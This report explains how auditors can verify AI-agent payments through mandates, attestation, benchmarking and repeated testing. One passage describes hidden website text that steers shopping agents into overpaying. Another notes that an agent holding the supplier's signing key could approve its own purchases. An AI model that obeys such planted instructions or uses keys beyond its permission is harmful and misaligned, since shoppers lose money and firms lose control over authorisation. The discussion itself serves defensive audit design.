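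Data protection law can conflict with keeping a complete record, because firms may not keep personal data for longer than they need it, and people can sometimes have it erased. Deleting a record would normally break the hash chain, but if the firm builds the chain or tree from the hash of each record, it can delete the record and keep the hash. Sharif's format uses a "tombstone", an entry that replaces the deleted content and preserves the chain. If the record had a salt, the firm should delete that too, or someone might still guess the content.

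After a deletion, the auditor can confirm that a record existed but cannot check what was in it. A firm could abuse this by deleting the records of 100,000 wrong declines and describing the deletions as routine privacy work. The auditor should count the tombstones (the markers left in place of deleted records) and compare them with erasure requests and the firm's retention schedule. If many of the deleted records came from one software release, that would need an explanation.

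## Proving who authorised an action and which software took it

A complete log can show that an agent paid a shop $40 at 14:03 and that nobody has altered the entry since. The auditor may still need to know whether the shopper authorised the payment and whether the firm had approved the software that made it. Several kinds of evidence can help establish this, and people call at least three of them "attestation".

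### Three meanings of attestation

| Kind | Who makes the statement | What it is about | Period | Who answers if it is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor's report | An independent accounting firm | Whether accounts or controls meet a stated standard | A stated date or period | The accounting firm |
| Management certification | A company's chief executive and finance chief | The company's financial report and the controls behind it | The quarter or year of the report | The two officers personally |
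| Cryptographic attestation | Whoever or whatever holds a signing key, including a chip | One message, such as a payment or a description of running code | The moment of signing | Nobody automatically; it depends on contracts and the law |

In the US, Section 302 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires the top two officers of a listed company to certify each quarterly and annual report. They state that, as far as they know, the report contains no material falsehood, and that they have evaluated the company's controls over what it discloses. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of listed companies, sets the US standard for auditing these companies' internal controls, *AS 2201* (2007). Under this standard, the auditor should modify its own report if the annual certification is misstated.

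A cryptographic signature shows only that the holder of a certain key signed a certain message, not that the message is true. A thief who steals the key can produce signatures as valid as the owner's. However, software can sign and check every payment, whereas the example firm's officers would certify its reports four times a year, and those four certifications would have to cover 24 million payments.

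### How a signed mandate works

A mandate is a signed statement of what a person has authorised an agent to do. Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a public specification for mandates, in September 2025. The example below follows the current version, set out in AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*.

Suppose a shopper wants a desk lamp and will accept either of two models, from either of two shops, for up to $45 by Friday. The shopper will not be there when a software agent buys it.

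1. The agent drafts these limits and sends them to a "trusted surface", a screen that runs fixed code with no language model behind it. A page in a banking app could do this job.
2. The shopper reads the limits and approves them, for example with a fingerprint. The software behind the screen signs them, which creates an open mandate. The mandate includes the agent's public key, so no other agent can use it.
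3. The agent finds one of the lamps for $40. The shop signs an offer that lists the item and the price.
4. The agent signs a closed mandate for this one purchase. It contains a hash of the shop's offer, so nobody can substitute another offer without detection.
5. The agent sends the mandates to the shopper's wallet provider, which checks them and issues a payment token. The agent gives the token to the shop, and the shop asks its payment processor to collect the money.
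6. The shop and the processor each sign a receipt that refers to the closed mandate by its hash.

AP2 uses two mandates at each stage. A checkout mandate covers the goods and goes to the shop, while a payment mandate covers the money and goes to the wallet provider and the processor. UCP, a shopping standard designed to work with AP2, describes the first as protecting the business and the second as protecting the funds.

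The example firm would be the processor here. Each party has its own checks:

| Party | What it checks |
|---|---|
| Wallet provider | The signatures are valid, and the amount, payee and card are within the shopper's limits |
| Shop | The purchase matches its own signed offer, and the item and shop are within the limits |
| Example firm | The payment token covers this purchase and no other |

Fixed code must carry out these checks, even if a company uses AI agents for the rest of the sale. If a party does not recognise a type of limit, it must treat the check as failed. The shop can then bring the shopper back to approve the purchase directly.

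AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* allows two arrangements for the signature in step 2. In one, the shopper signs with their own key, using a digital credential from an outside issuer, such as a bank, that also vouches for the screen that asks for consent. In the other, the company that supplies the agent signs on the shopper's behalf, so the evidence of consent is that company's word. The supplier must keep its signing key out of the agent's reach, because an agent that could use the key could approve its own purchases. An auditor should find out which arrangement a firm accepts and, in the second case, how the supplier protects the key.

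### Testing the mandate checks

An auditor investigating a disputed payment can repeat the checks by recalculating the hash of the shop's offer, then confirming that it matches both mandates and that the receipts refer to the same purchase. The auditor needs the original files for this, not summaries.

As the processor, the example firm could supply the payment mandate and its receipt, but the shop or the agent would hold the checkout mandate. The firm's auditor could therefore confirm that $40 was within the limit, but not what the shopper received. AP2 doesn't set rules for keeping and retrieving this evidence, so the firm would need an agreement with its shops.

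Some limits depend on more than one payment. For example, an open mandate can allow monthly purchases up to a total budget of $1,000. To check the budget, a party needs a reliable record of what the agent has already spent, which the signature does not provide.

An agent might also use the same mandate twice. AP2 forbids the agent to present a mandate for a second purchase until it has received a receipt rejecting the first, but this depends on the agent's own software following the rule. Wallet providers and processors may reject overlapping mandates but do not have to. An auditor can search for two successful receipts under a mandate that allowed only one purchase.

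The currency units used for spending limits also need testing. The AP2 documentation defines the maximum amount in cents, but one of its examples sets the maximum at 100.50, which makes sense only in dollars. If the shopper's app wrote the $45 limit as 4500 and the wallet provider read that as dollars, the agent could spend $4,500. A test payment of $46 would reveal the mistake.

The specification may still change. Two working groups at the FIDO Alliance, an industry body best known for sign-in standards, are taking it over. Google's sample programs use simulated payment providers, so firms can use them to learn how the messages fit together, but not how often the checks fail in live use.

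### The Visa and Mastercard schemes

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol concentrates on identifying the agent. The agent signs its request to the shop's website, and Visa says the shop's main task is to check that signature with the agent's public key. VentureBeat reports that shops check signatures against Visa's registry of approved agents. The agent also indicates whether it is browsing or buying, and passes on data that helps the shop recognise an existing customer. It can also send payment details, though this is optional.

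A thief might copy a signed request and send it again. Cloudflare's *Securing agentic commerce* explains that each signature includes a single-use value, so the shop can reject a repeat. In its example, the signature also expires an hour after it is created.

Mastercard's scheme, Verifiable Intent, is closer to AP2 because it records what the shopper agreed to. Its specification uses two signed layers when the shopper confirms the final purchase and three when the agent acts alone within limits. Mastercard has published it as open source and says it can work with other payment networks. A FIDO Alliance article describes it as compatible with AP2, so a firm may handle both in the same payment.

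Under Verifiable Intent, each party sees only the data it needs, and none sees the full record. This protects shoppers, but an auditor may have to collect parts of the record from the shop, the card issuer and the agent's supplier to reconstruct one purchase. The specification does not cover dispute resolution or key management.

An approved agent could pass Visa's identity check and still buy the wrong lamp. Checking the purchase against a Mastercard or AP2 mandate could reveal the mistake, but only if the shopper's limits specified which lamp to buy.

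### What a valid signature leaves open

An agent can stay within its mandate and still choose badly. Suppose the second shop sells an acceptable lamp for $32, but hidden text on the first shop's website persuades agents to buy there for $45. If 2,000 agents do so, shoppers overpay by $26,000, even though every signature is valid. The threat analysis in the AP2 documentation includes the risk that planted instructions lead an agent to "make poor purchase decisions" and relies on the limits to cap the loss.

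Spending limits catch fewer errors when they are broad. If a shop owner lets an agent pay any supplier up to $500 and the agent misreads a $40 bill as $400, the payment will pass every check, whereas a $50 limit would have blocked it. People may also approve broad limits without reading them, for the same reasons that payment reviewers stop looking closely at what they approve.

Suppose the example firm's finance chief signs one year-long mandate that lets an agent move up to $100,000 at a time between the firm's accounts. The agent makes about 12,000 moves averaging $80,000. The signature is good evidence that the finance chief delegated this work, but almost no evidence that any particular move was sensible. An auditor could rank the mandates by the number of payments each one supports and by how far its limit exceeds the usual amount. The mandates at the top need other evidence.

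Gong draws a related distinction between authorising an account and establishing that every economically important step stayed within the mandate. An agent may rely on an outside model, a data supplier and another agent before it pays, and each of these may rely on further companies. The current version of AP2 does not cover one shopping agent passing a mandate to another. If that happened, the agent that gave the final signature might not be the one that chose the product.

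Most of the example firm's actions would have no customer mandate, because no shopper authorises a fraud decline or a reconciliation match. Their authority comes from the manager who approved the rule or the software release, and that one approval may cover 2,000,000 actions a month. For a wrong decline, the auditor would look for that approval and then check that the approved release was the one running.

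### Checking which code was running

Remote attestation lets one computer prove to another what software it has loaded. RFC 9334, published by the IETF, describes the general design. When a server starts, a security chip calculates a hash of the code, called a measurement. A verifier sends the server a random number, and the chip signs it together with the measurement, using a key that should never leave the chip. The random number shows that the response is new. The verifier then checks that the chip is genuine and compares the measurement with the one it expects for the approved release.

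Using a special chip to measure the software on each server could have exposed the server at Knight Capital that lacked the new code, because its measurement would have differed from the others. An ordinary comparison of the servers' files would also have worked, without a special chip. The chip matters more when the auditor does not trust the people who run the servers, or when another company runs them.

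A valid measurement of a server's software at 09:00 does not show which server declined a payment at 14:03. The payment record needs its own link to the measured software, such as a signature from a key that only this software can use. Kuehlewind and Birkholz propose that each record include the measurement evidence, a verifier's conclusion, or a reference to either. They would also accept weaker statements that a service signs about itself, so an auditor needs to know which type a record contains. They suggest that records also state when no evidence was available.

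Remote attestation cannot show that the approved code was correct. The release that wrongly declined 100,000 payments would have matched its expected measurement every time. The measurement may also leave out settings that the software reads from a database. If the fraud cut-off is one of them, someone could lower it from 0.90 to 0.80 without changing the measurement. The method also depends on the chip's security, and researchers have extracted signing keys from some designs.

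The number of checks depends on how many servers the firm has, not on how many payments it handles. Checking eight servers every hour takes 5,760 checks in a 30-day month. The firm also needs suitable hardware and a list of expected measurements that it updates with every software release. If someone forgets to update the list, good servers will fail the check.

### Proving that a stated model produced an output

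A proof of model execution shows that a particular model produced a particular output. It suits a supplier that wants to keep its model secret, because an auditor can check the proof without seeing the model. The supplier first publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes the model's parameters (the numbers it learned in training) without revealing them. After the model scores a payment, the supplier produces a mathematical proof that the committed parameters and the recorded inputs give a score of 0.93.

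Making the proof usually takes far more computing than running the model, and how much more depends heavily on the model's size and the proof method. If each proof took one minute on one machine, proofs for all 2,000,000 of the example firm's fraud decisions would take 33,333 machine-hours a month, or about 46 machines running constantly. Proofs for the 1,000 treasury moves would take under 17 hours on one machine. At that speed, the firm might reasonably ask for a proof of every treasury decision but only a selection of fraud scores. The supplier would have to commit to all the scores before learning which ones the auditor had selected.

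If the supplier will give the auditor a copy of the fraud model, the auditor can simply rerun the scores and needs no proof.

Agents are harder to cover with a proof. A language model often uses random numbers to choose its words, so the proof has to include those numbers. An agent may also call the model dozens of times in one task and use several tools between calls. A proof for one model call does not show that a tool returned the right bank balance.

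Even a perfect proof shows only that the calculation was done as claimed. If the fraud model mistakenly gives an honest shopper a fraud score of 0.93, the proof confirms only that the model produced that score.

### Models that a vendor hosts

Many firms send requests to a language model on the vendor's servers. The reply may include a model name and version, but the firm cannot verify what software those servers are running unless the vendor offers remote attestation. Otherwise, the firm has to trust that the same name still refers to the same model.

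Aldridge and Krawciw want firms to log the vendor's model identifier and version every time they use an outside model to make a decision. With that record, a firm is less likely to mistake a vendor's update for a change in thieves' behaviour.

They also recommend recording whether the firm sent the vendor any data that their contract excludes, such as full card numbers. For example, a tool that summarises fraud cases may at first receive only a payment number and a score. Someone may later connect it to the full case file, where a memo contains an account number. The firm could not detect this from the vendor's promise about how it handles data, because the mistake is in what the firm sent.

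For vendor software that turns costs or risks into decisions, they propose a right to replay, which would let the firm rerun the same version with one set of inputs changed and everything else held constant, without seeing the model's parameters. In their simulation of a trading system, a monitor with replay access detected a harmful change after 7 periods, compared with 55 without it. Across a wider range of settings, the monitor without replay was about three times slower on average. The data were synthetic, so the figures illustrate the benefit but do not predict it for a payment firm.

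Replay works only while the vendor keeps the old version available. If the vendor retires a model in June, an auditor who arrives in September cannot rerun March's decisions. A firm could ask in its contract that the vendor keep old versions available until the firm's annual audit ends.

### Assurance reports on service providers

A firm's auditor usually cannot test every supplier's systems directly. Suppliers that process financial records for many customers therefore often hire an independent accounting firm, known as the service auditor, to examine their controls once on behalf of all those customers. In the US, the service auditor usually issues a SOC 1 report. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls at one date, and a Type 2 report also covers how they worked over a period.

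Paragraphs B17 to B27 of AS 2201 explain how a customer's auditor may use such a report. A report without tests of the controls gives no evidence that they worked. If there were tests, the auditor should consider the period they covered, their scope and their results, and ask about the service auditor's reputation, competence and independence. Some reports assume that customers do certain work, such as reviewing unmatched deposits each week. If nobody at the example firm does that review, the supplier's clean report is not enough.

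Suppose the example firm uses an outside supplier's agent for all its reconciliation matches. The firm's financial year ends on 31 December, but the supplier's report covers January to September. The agent makes about 6,000,000 matches for the firm from October to December, and the service auditor has tested none of them.

When the gap is significant, the PCAOB standard calls for additional procedures, though these paragraphs do not define "significant" as a number of months. The auditor should ask the firm's managers about changes at the supplier, including new contracts, different reports and processing errors. The auditor needs more evidence when the gap is longer, the service is more important or the changes are more significant. To get it, the auditor can contact the supplier through the firm, ask for more work by a service auditor or visit the supplier. The auditor can also test the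 firm's own checks on the supplier, for example by redoing a selection of matches.

A model change in the middle of the period weakens the report in a way that its dates do not reveal. Suppose the supplier replaced the agent's language model on 1 July, and the service auditor tested five matches a month from January to September:

| Period | Model in use | Matches for the example firm | Matches the service auditor tested |
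|---|---|---|---|
| January to June | Old | 12,000,000 | 30 |
| July to September | New | 6,000,000 | 15 |
| October to December | New | 6,000,000 | 0 |

The report covers nine months, but only 15 of its 45 tests concern the model that made half the year's matches. How this affects the audit depends on the opinion. An opinion on the firm's internal controls concerns a single date, 31 December, when only the new model was running. If the auditor also wants to rely on the matches to reduce other work on the annual accounts, the controls must have worked throughout the period of reliance, so both models matter.

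The firm's managers may not know that the model changed. The supplier could describe the control as "software matches deposits to sales" both before and after 1 July, and the description would be accurate both times. The auditor should therefore ask for the dates of model changes and for any tests the supplier ran before each one. It should also ask whether the supplier's SOC 1 report covers the company that hosts the language model, since these reports can leave out a supplier's own suppliers.

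The firm's auditor remains responsible for its own opinion and, under the standard, should not refer to the service auditor's report in it. The firm's officers also cannot exclude outsourced work from their certification merely because another company does it.

### Disclosing outside models

Aldridge and Krawciw also propose that financial firms disclose the outside services their automated decisions depend on. For fraud systems, these include scoring vendors and databases where firms pool reports of suspicious devices and accounts. Each firm would also estimate how much its decisions rely on shared information rather than its own. This would be a statement by the firm's management, not an auditor's opinion or a cryptographic proof.

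The disclosures are meant to reveal common causes that no single firm can see. If a bad update from a scoring vendor made 30 payment companies decline the same honest shoppers, a supervisor could use the disclosures to see that all 30 used the same vendor.

Vendor names should be fairly easy to collect, although a firm may not know which models its vendors use. Estimates of dependence would be less reliable, because firms could measure the influence of a shared score in different ways. Two firms with the same system might report 40% and 70%. Supervisors would have to choose one method before comparing the figures.

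### What each kind of evidence can establish

| Evidence | Question it answers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's signature in Visa's scheme | Is this an approved agent? | Whether the shopper wanted this purchase |
| Signed mandate | Was the payment within limits that someone approved? | Whether the limits were tight and the choice was good |
| Shop's signed offer and the receipts | What did the shop offer, and did the purchase go through? | Whether the right goods arrived |
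| Remote attestation | Was the expected code running on a genuine chip? | Whether the code, settings and inputs were right |
| Proof of model execution | Did this model produce this output from these inputs? | Whether the output was sensible |
| Vendor's stated model version | Which model does the vendor claim it used? | Whether the claim is true |
| Service auditor's report with tests | Did the supplier's controls work during the stated period? | Later months, and models the tests barely covered |
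| Management certification | Which officers take responsibility for the financial report? | Whether any single action was right |

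## Whether one test can show that an automated control worked

Signatures and version records can show which software ran, but the auditor has to test that software to find out whether it was an effective control. Auditors usually run far fewer tests on an automated control than on a manual one.

The three-way match, a common control over payments to suppliers, shows why. Before a firm pays an invoice, a clerk or a program compares it with the purchase order (what the firm agreed to buy) and the receiving record (what arrived). Suppose the example firm orders 100 card readers at $40 each and receives all of them. The control should pass an invoice for $4,000 but not one for $4,400.

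A clerk may catch the $4,400 invoice on Monday and miss a similar one on Friday. One correct match is therefore weak evidence about the others, and the auditor tests matches from across the year. A fixed rule does not get tired. If it holds one invoice priced 10% above the order, it should hold every invoice like it, so the auditor may test one case for each scenario:

| Scenario | Test invoice | Correct result |
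|---|---|---|
| Everything agrees | 100 readers at $40, 100 received | Pay |
| Price too high | 100 readers at $44, 100 received | Hold |
| Short delivery | 100 readers at $40, 90 received | Hold |
| Repeat invoice | An invoice number the firm has already paid | Hold |
| No order | 100 readers that nobody ordered | Hold |

These five tests might be enough whether the rule handles 100 invoices a month or 100,000.

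### The reasoning behind benchmarking

Under paragraphs B28 to B33 of the PCAOB's standard AS 2201, an auditor can also rely on a test from an earlier year. This is called benchmarking, and the earlier test is the baseline. The reasoning is that entirely automated controls generally do not break down through human failure, so a control that worked at the baseline should still work if nothing has changed.

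The auditor may skip the repeat test only if the firm has effective controls over program changes, access to programs, and computer operations, and the auditor continues to test those controls. The auditor must also verify that the automated control has not changed. A reliable report of each program's last compilation date can help.

An unchanged program can give different results if the data it uses changes. The standard's example is an interest calculation that depends on a table of rates. The example firm's matching rule might read its price tolerance from a settings table. If someone raises the tolerance from 1% to 10%, the firm will pay the $4,400 invoice.

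The auditor also has to renew the baseline from time to time. The standard sets no fixed interval, but a change in the business is one reason to renew the baseline. For example, a control designed only for positive amounts may fail once the firm starts posting credits.

Under paragraph B9, the auditor must test a control directly and cannot conclude that it works just because other audit work found no errors in the accounts.

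### Applying the premises to three kinds of software

The benchmarking paragraphs do not specify how many cases the first test needs. Testing one case per scenario also relies on the software handling similar cases the same way, and some software does this more reliably than others.

| Premise | Fixed matching rule | Retrained fraud model | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same input gives the same result | Yes | Normally, until the next retraining | Not reliably |
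| One case can represent a scenario | Usually | No | No |
| The firm controls every change | Usually | Usually, if it trains the model itself | Not if a vendor hosts the language model |
| The auditor can verify that nothing changed | Yes, from the program and its settings | Only with the model's parameter file as well | Only with the prompt, documents, tools and language model as well |

Between retrainings, a fraud model normally gives the same test case the same score, so running it twice adds no evidence. But one overseas purchase cannot represent all of them. The model may score one at 0.95 and the next at 0.40 because they differ in a dozen other features, so the auditor needs to test many past payments for each scenario.

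Retraining a model creates a new control, so if the firm retrains every month, a test in March covers one of the year's 12 versions. The program's compilation date may stay the same, because retraining may change nothing but the parameter file. To see the effect of retraining, the firm can run the old and new versions on the same 10,000 past payments. If they disagree on 40, a person can examine those 40. At that rate, retraining would change about 8,000 of the month's 2,000,000 decisions.

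An AI agent that performs the three-way match has more parts that can change. It might read the invoice from an email, search for the order and consult the firm's purchasing policy. If someone adds a memo allowing surcharges of up to 10%, the agent may retrieve it and pay the $4,400 invoice. Editing the prompt could have the same effect. The memo and the prompt work much like the rule's tolerance table, but they are harder to list because the agent may choose which documents to read.

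The standard treats purchased software as well suited to benchmarking when program changes are unlikely, for example because the vendor does not let customers modify the code. But the vendor of a hosted language model can change it even when customers cannot, so customers' lack of access is not evidence that the model has stayed the same.

Even an unchanged agent may pass a single test by luck. Suppose it wrongly pays the $4,400 invoice once in every ten attempts on average, and each attempt is independent. It will pass one test 90% of the time, but 20 in a row only 12% of the time. If it makes the mistake once in 100 attempts, it will pass all 20 tests 82% of the time. The firm would need about 300 tests for a 95% chance of seeing the mistake at least once.

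### How often language models repeat an answer

In *LLM Output Drift*, Khatchadourian and Franco (2025) gave five language models the same financial tasks 16 times each. The models answered questions about banks' annual reports, wrote database queries and drafted short client messages. The researchers varied the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words. At zero, the model should always choose the most likely next word.

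The table gives the share of runs that produced identical text:

| Model | Report questions, temperature 0 | Report questions, temperature 0.2 | Database queries, temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100% | 56.3% | 100% |
| Granite 3 8B | 100% | 87.5% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75% | 56.3% | 100% |
| Mistral Medium | 56.3% | 25% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |

Setting the temperature to zero therefore did not make every model's answers repeatable. One reason is that a server processes many customers' requests together, and the size of the group can slightly change the arithmetic. Khatchadourian and Franco cite an experiment by Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, in which a large model at temperature zero gave 80 different answers when it ran the same prompt 1,000 times. They also cite a fault that Anthropic reported in September 2025, which caused random anomalies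 in its Claude models only at certain group sizes. A customer who logged only the model's name would probably have seen no change in the log.

They recommend the two smallest models for regulated work, but the evidence is limited. At the 95% confidence level, sixteen identical runs are consistent with a true repeat rate as low as 80.6%. The test counted any difference in wording as a failure, even if the facts were the same, and did not measure whether the answers were correct. Both authors work for IBM, which makes Granite, one of the two models they recommend.

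The study's check on database results also allowed totals to be off by up to 5%, which the study describes as reflecting materiality practice. For the example firm's $80 million of monthly payments, that would allow an error of $4 million.

Whether an agent repeats its decision and its checks matters more to auditors than whether it repeats its wording. Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, analysed 2,957 runs on invented cases. In one task, agents decided whether to escalate, dismiss or investigate a suspicious transaction, and in the other, whether to fix, escalate or quarantine a faulty data record. The table shows the share of cases in which every run gave the same decision, and the share in which every run used the same tools in the same order.

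| Model | Runs per case | Alerts: same decision | Alerts: same steps | Data faults: same decision | Data faults: same steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8 | 100% | 100% | 94% | 94% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 8 | 86% | 92% | 84% | 74% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3 | 68% | 66% | 94% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3 | 82% | 44% | 84% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 3 | 72% | 44% | 64% | 20% |

Each task had 50 cases, but Opus handled only 25 of the data faults. A sixth model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, handled 44 alerts and repeated its decision on 68% of them.

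The number of runs affects these percentages. If an agent gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, three runs will all agree 73% of the time, but eight will all agree only 43% of the time. The Gemini and Claude models had only three runs per case, so eight would probably have shown more disagreement.

In one case, a trade record contained a negative price. Claude Sonnet 4 quarantined it in all three runs, but called the tool for alerting a person in only one. An auditor who compared only the final decisions would have seen no difference. If the firm's procedure required the alert, two of the three runs would have deviated from it.

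An agent can give the same answer every time without doing the work. Khatchadourian also ran a model, Granite 3.3, that never used its tools. For each alert, it gave the same decision in all eight runs without checking a customer profile or a sanctions list. His later study, *DFAH-Bench* (2026), adds that an agent may repeat a decision because it overlooks the same fact every time.

Some of the agreement may come from the test software. When the software could not find a valid decision in a model's answer, it filled in "investigate" or "quarantine", and the records do not separate these defaults from real answers. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not apply to agents that firms were using in late 2026. The rates are still good evidence against assuming, without testing, that an agent will repeat its decisions.

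### COSO's guidance on generative AI

The Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), a joint body of five accounting, finance and auditing associations, has a 2013 framework that companies can use to evaluate their internal controls. COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)*, published in February 2026, explains how to apply that framework to generative AI, including agents. It starts from the premise that such systems are "probabilistic, not deterministic", so a firm should treat their outputs as claims to validate. It also warns that models, prompts and data can change often.

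COSO suggests that firms may need to rethink what counts as a control failure. A firm might set tolerances for several measures, such as accuracy, data leaks and how often the model changes, instead of using a single pass or fail.

For automated transaction processing and reconciliation, the guidance lists these controls, among others:

| Purpose | Controls |
|---|---|
| Separating duties | Define who may post entries, and keep people who configure the system from reviewing its work |
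| Limiting automatic entries | Let the system post only above a validated confidence threshold, and send exceptions to people |
| Controlling changes | Lock the settings, require several people to approve a change, and check stability afterwards |
| Checking results | Periodically redo reconciliations by hand, and track errors and the queue of exceptions |
| Keeping evidence | Keep a full trail of unattended entries, and record why people override the system |

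The suggested metrics are the share of automatic entries within tolerance, the age of unresolved exceptions, and the rates at which people reverse or override entries. A low reversal rate may mean that the matches are correct or that people haven't noticed the wrong ones. Redoing reconciliations by hand is better evidence because it can find errors that both the system and its users missed.

The guidance also defines "AI reliance" as managers depending on an AI system's output as part of the evidence that a financial reporting control works. For example, a firm relies on AI if software matches journal entries to documents and a manager approves the entries based on that output alone. The firm should then record the prompt, settings and model version, explain how it chose samples, and keep evidence of how it resolved exceptions.

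In COSO's example of non-reliance, an employee redoes all or a sample of the software's suggested matches. Sampling doesn't fit non-reliance well, because if the employee redoes 50 of 1,000 matches, the firm still relies on the software for the other 950.

COSO's announcement calls the guidance "audit-ready", but the guidance does not set a minimum confidence threshold, a number of repeat runs or an interval between tests. It describes its lists as "minimum control expectations" and its appendix examples as illustrative. KPMG's *COSO releases GenAI roadmap* (2026) says the guidance does not update the 2013 framework and is not meant to establish required controls. Two firms could therefore both follow the guidance and test their agents very differently.

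### A longer test for agents

The single test needs several changes before an auditor can use it on an agent. The firm can do most of this work, and the auditor can repeat part of it.

1. Fix and record the configuration, including the model version, prompt, temperature, tools, permissions, documents and data tables. The record should show what the software actually sent. In Khatchadourian's study, the logs gave the Claude models' temperature as zero, but the requests had left the setting out, so the models ran at the vendor's default.
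2. Decide in advance which results are correct and what error rate is acceptable. For an invoice, the decision, supplier, amount and order number have to be right, and so does any required step, such as alerting a person. The wording of the agent's explanation can vary.
3. Run each case many times with the settings the firm uses in live work. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) tested agents at a temperature of 1.0 for this reason, because it is the default at most vendors.
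4. Examine every case in which the decision or the steps changed. Looking up an order before a receipt, or after it, may not matter. Skipping the receipt does.
5. Test again after each change, and also on a schedule.

The firm has to reset its test data between runs. Otherwise, an invoice that the agent pays in the first run becomes a duplicate in the second, and the correct result changes. The firm should also keep records of failed attempts, because a successful retry can hide them.

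Running one invoice 30 times shows how much the agent varies on that invoice, but not how it handles others. The example firm might prepare 20 different invoices for each of the five scenarios and run each one 30 times, for a total of 3,000 runs. At five cents a run, a full test would cost $150, and ten tests a year $1,500. Preparing the invoices and agreeing on the correct results would probably cost more.

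Firms need scheduled tests because they may not know about a change. In one of COSO's example cases, a contract-reading tool became less accurate after a vendor updated its software for reading scanned documents. Quarterly monitoring caught the problem, and the team restored the old version within 24 hours. But a fault that appears just after a quarterly check could go unnoticed for about three months. A smaller weekly test would reduce that to about a week, if the fault was large enough for the test to detect.

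A change outside the software can also make a new test necessary. In another of COSO's cases, a system used past invoice patterns to record expected expenses. When a supplier switched from monthly to quarterly bills, the system stopped recording the monthly expense. The model and prompt could have been unchanged after the switch, so a version check would not have revealed the problem. The firm needed test cases with the new billing pattern.

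### Placing a fixed rule after the agent

A firm may not need to make the agent consistent if a fixed rule checks its work before any money moves. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (Mandl, Mandl and Häusl, 2026) proposes this arrangement for software development. The language model may take different routes to a result, but the result takes effect only if it meets conditions the firm fixed in advance.

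In the three-way match, the agent could read the invoice and propose an order number, quantity and price. A conventional program would then look up the order and receiving record in the firm's own systems and compare them with the proposal. If the agent proposed paying $4,400 against the $4,000 order, the program would hold the payment every time. The program is an entirely automated control with a few defined scenarios, so the auditor could test each scenario once and benchmark the program in later years.

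This is a good reason not to abandon benchmarking just because a language model is involved. But it applies only to what the rule checks, and only if the agent has no other way to release a payment or change the order, so an auditor should test the agent's access as well as the rule.

The rule also needs reliable inputs. Suppose an order of 200 readers has arrived in full, and the supplier sends the same invoice for 100 of them twice. The agent reads the invoice number correctly the first time but misreads one digit on the second copy. The duplicate check finds no earlier payment under that number and the quantity is within the order, so the firm pays another $4,000, even though the rule has worked exactly as it did at the baseline.

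A confidence threshold has the same weakness. A program can apply a threshold of 0.95 perfectly and still post a wrong match that the agent gave a confidence of 0.98. Benchmarking the threshold would provide no evidence about whether the agent's confidence was justified.

Some rules allow more than one result. If two departments have each ordered 100 readers at $40 and both deliveries have arrived, the agent could assign the invoice to either order and still satisfy the rule. The total payment would be right, but the cost might go to the wrong department. Mandl and colleagues accept that different runs may produce different permitted results, and suggest stricter rules, comparisons of several runs or human review where the stakes are high.

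Checks can also happen before an agent acts. In *Harness Engineering for Predictable Agentic Systems* (2026), software rejected any plan that did not fit a required format and asked for a new one before the agent could use any tool. With this check, the agents' behaviour was fully repeatable in all four test conditions, and they completed more tasks successfully. A plan in the right format can still name the wrong supplier, so a payment firm would need the later check too.

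For the example firm, the auditor could benchmark the program that compares prices and quantities, and use repeated runs to test how accurately the agent reads invoice numbers. The firm could reduce the testing of the agent by having suppliers submit invoices through a form with a separate field for the number, so the agent no longer has to read it.

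## Checking every action by machine

Tests on prepared invoices show how a program or an agent is likely to behave. Software can also check every action the program or agent took in live work during the month, which auditors call full-population testing. This method suits questions that software can answer by comparing two records or repeating a calculation.

### What software can test on every payment

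Suppose the example firm charges shops 3% of each payment, or $1.20 on a $40 sale. A program can recalculate all 2,000,000 fees in minutes and list every fee that differs from the amount charged. The table shows this test and four others.

| Test | What the program compares | An error it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fees | The fee charged with the fee recalculated from the shop's contract rate | Someone typed the wrong contract rate into the system |
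| Duplicate payments | Payee, amount and invoice number across all payments | The second copy has a misread invoice number |
| Breached limits | Each action, and each running total, with the limit in force that day | A slow loss that stays under every limit |
| Missing approvals | Each payment that needed approval with a record of who approved it and when | The approver clicked without looking |
| Unmatched entries | Bank deposits with sales, in both directions | Two $40 deposits matched to each other's sales |

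The program has to check each action against the rules that applied when it was taken, or it will flag actions that were allowed and pass some that were not.

These tests give an exact count, which a sample cannot. If the program finds 37 payments that meet its definition of a duplicate, the records it read contain exactly 37, and the firm has a list of them.

### From continuous auditing to present practice

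Continuous auditing means running automatic audit tests frequently instead of once a year. Miklos Vasarhelyi and Fern Halper developed an early system at AT&T Bell Laboratories in 1989 and described the method in 1991. The system analysed the company's billing data and raised alarms when something looked wrong.

Frequent tests can limit the damage, though they do not have to run every second. The bad software release that wrongly declined 100,000 payments in a month declined about 3,300 a day. A nightly test of the share of payments declined could have revealed the jump after the first day. However, if the operations team comes to depend on the auditor's nightly test, the test becomes one of the firm's own controls, and someone other than the auditor should audit it.

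Later researchers used the records that business software keeps of each step in a transaction. In process mining, a program reconstructs the sequence of steps from these records and compares it with the sequence the firm prescribed. Jans, Alles and Vasarhelyi, in *Internal Auditing and Process Mining*, give an example with one invoice:

| Time on 12 February | Step |
|---|---|
| 8:23 | Mike enters an invoice for $100, with a posting date of 10 February |
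| 8:43 | John changes the amount to $120 |
| 8:44 | John signs the invoice |

The finished invoice shows $120, a signature and the earlier date, so an auditor who looked only at that invoice would see nothing unusual. A program that reads the whole history can find every invoice whose approver also changed the amount. But John may have corrected Mike's typing error, so someone still has to check the supplier's bill.

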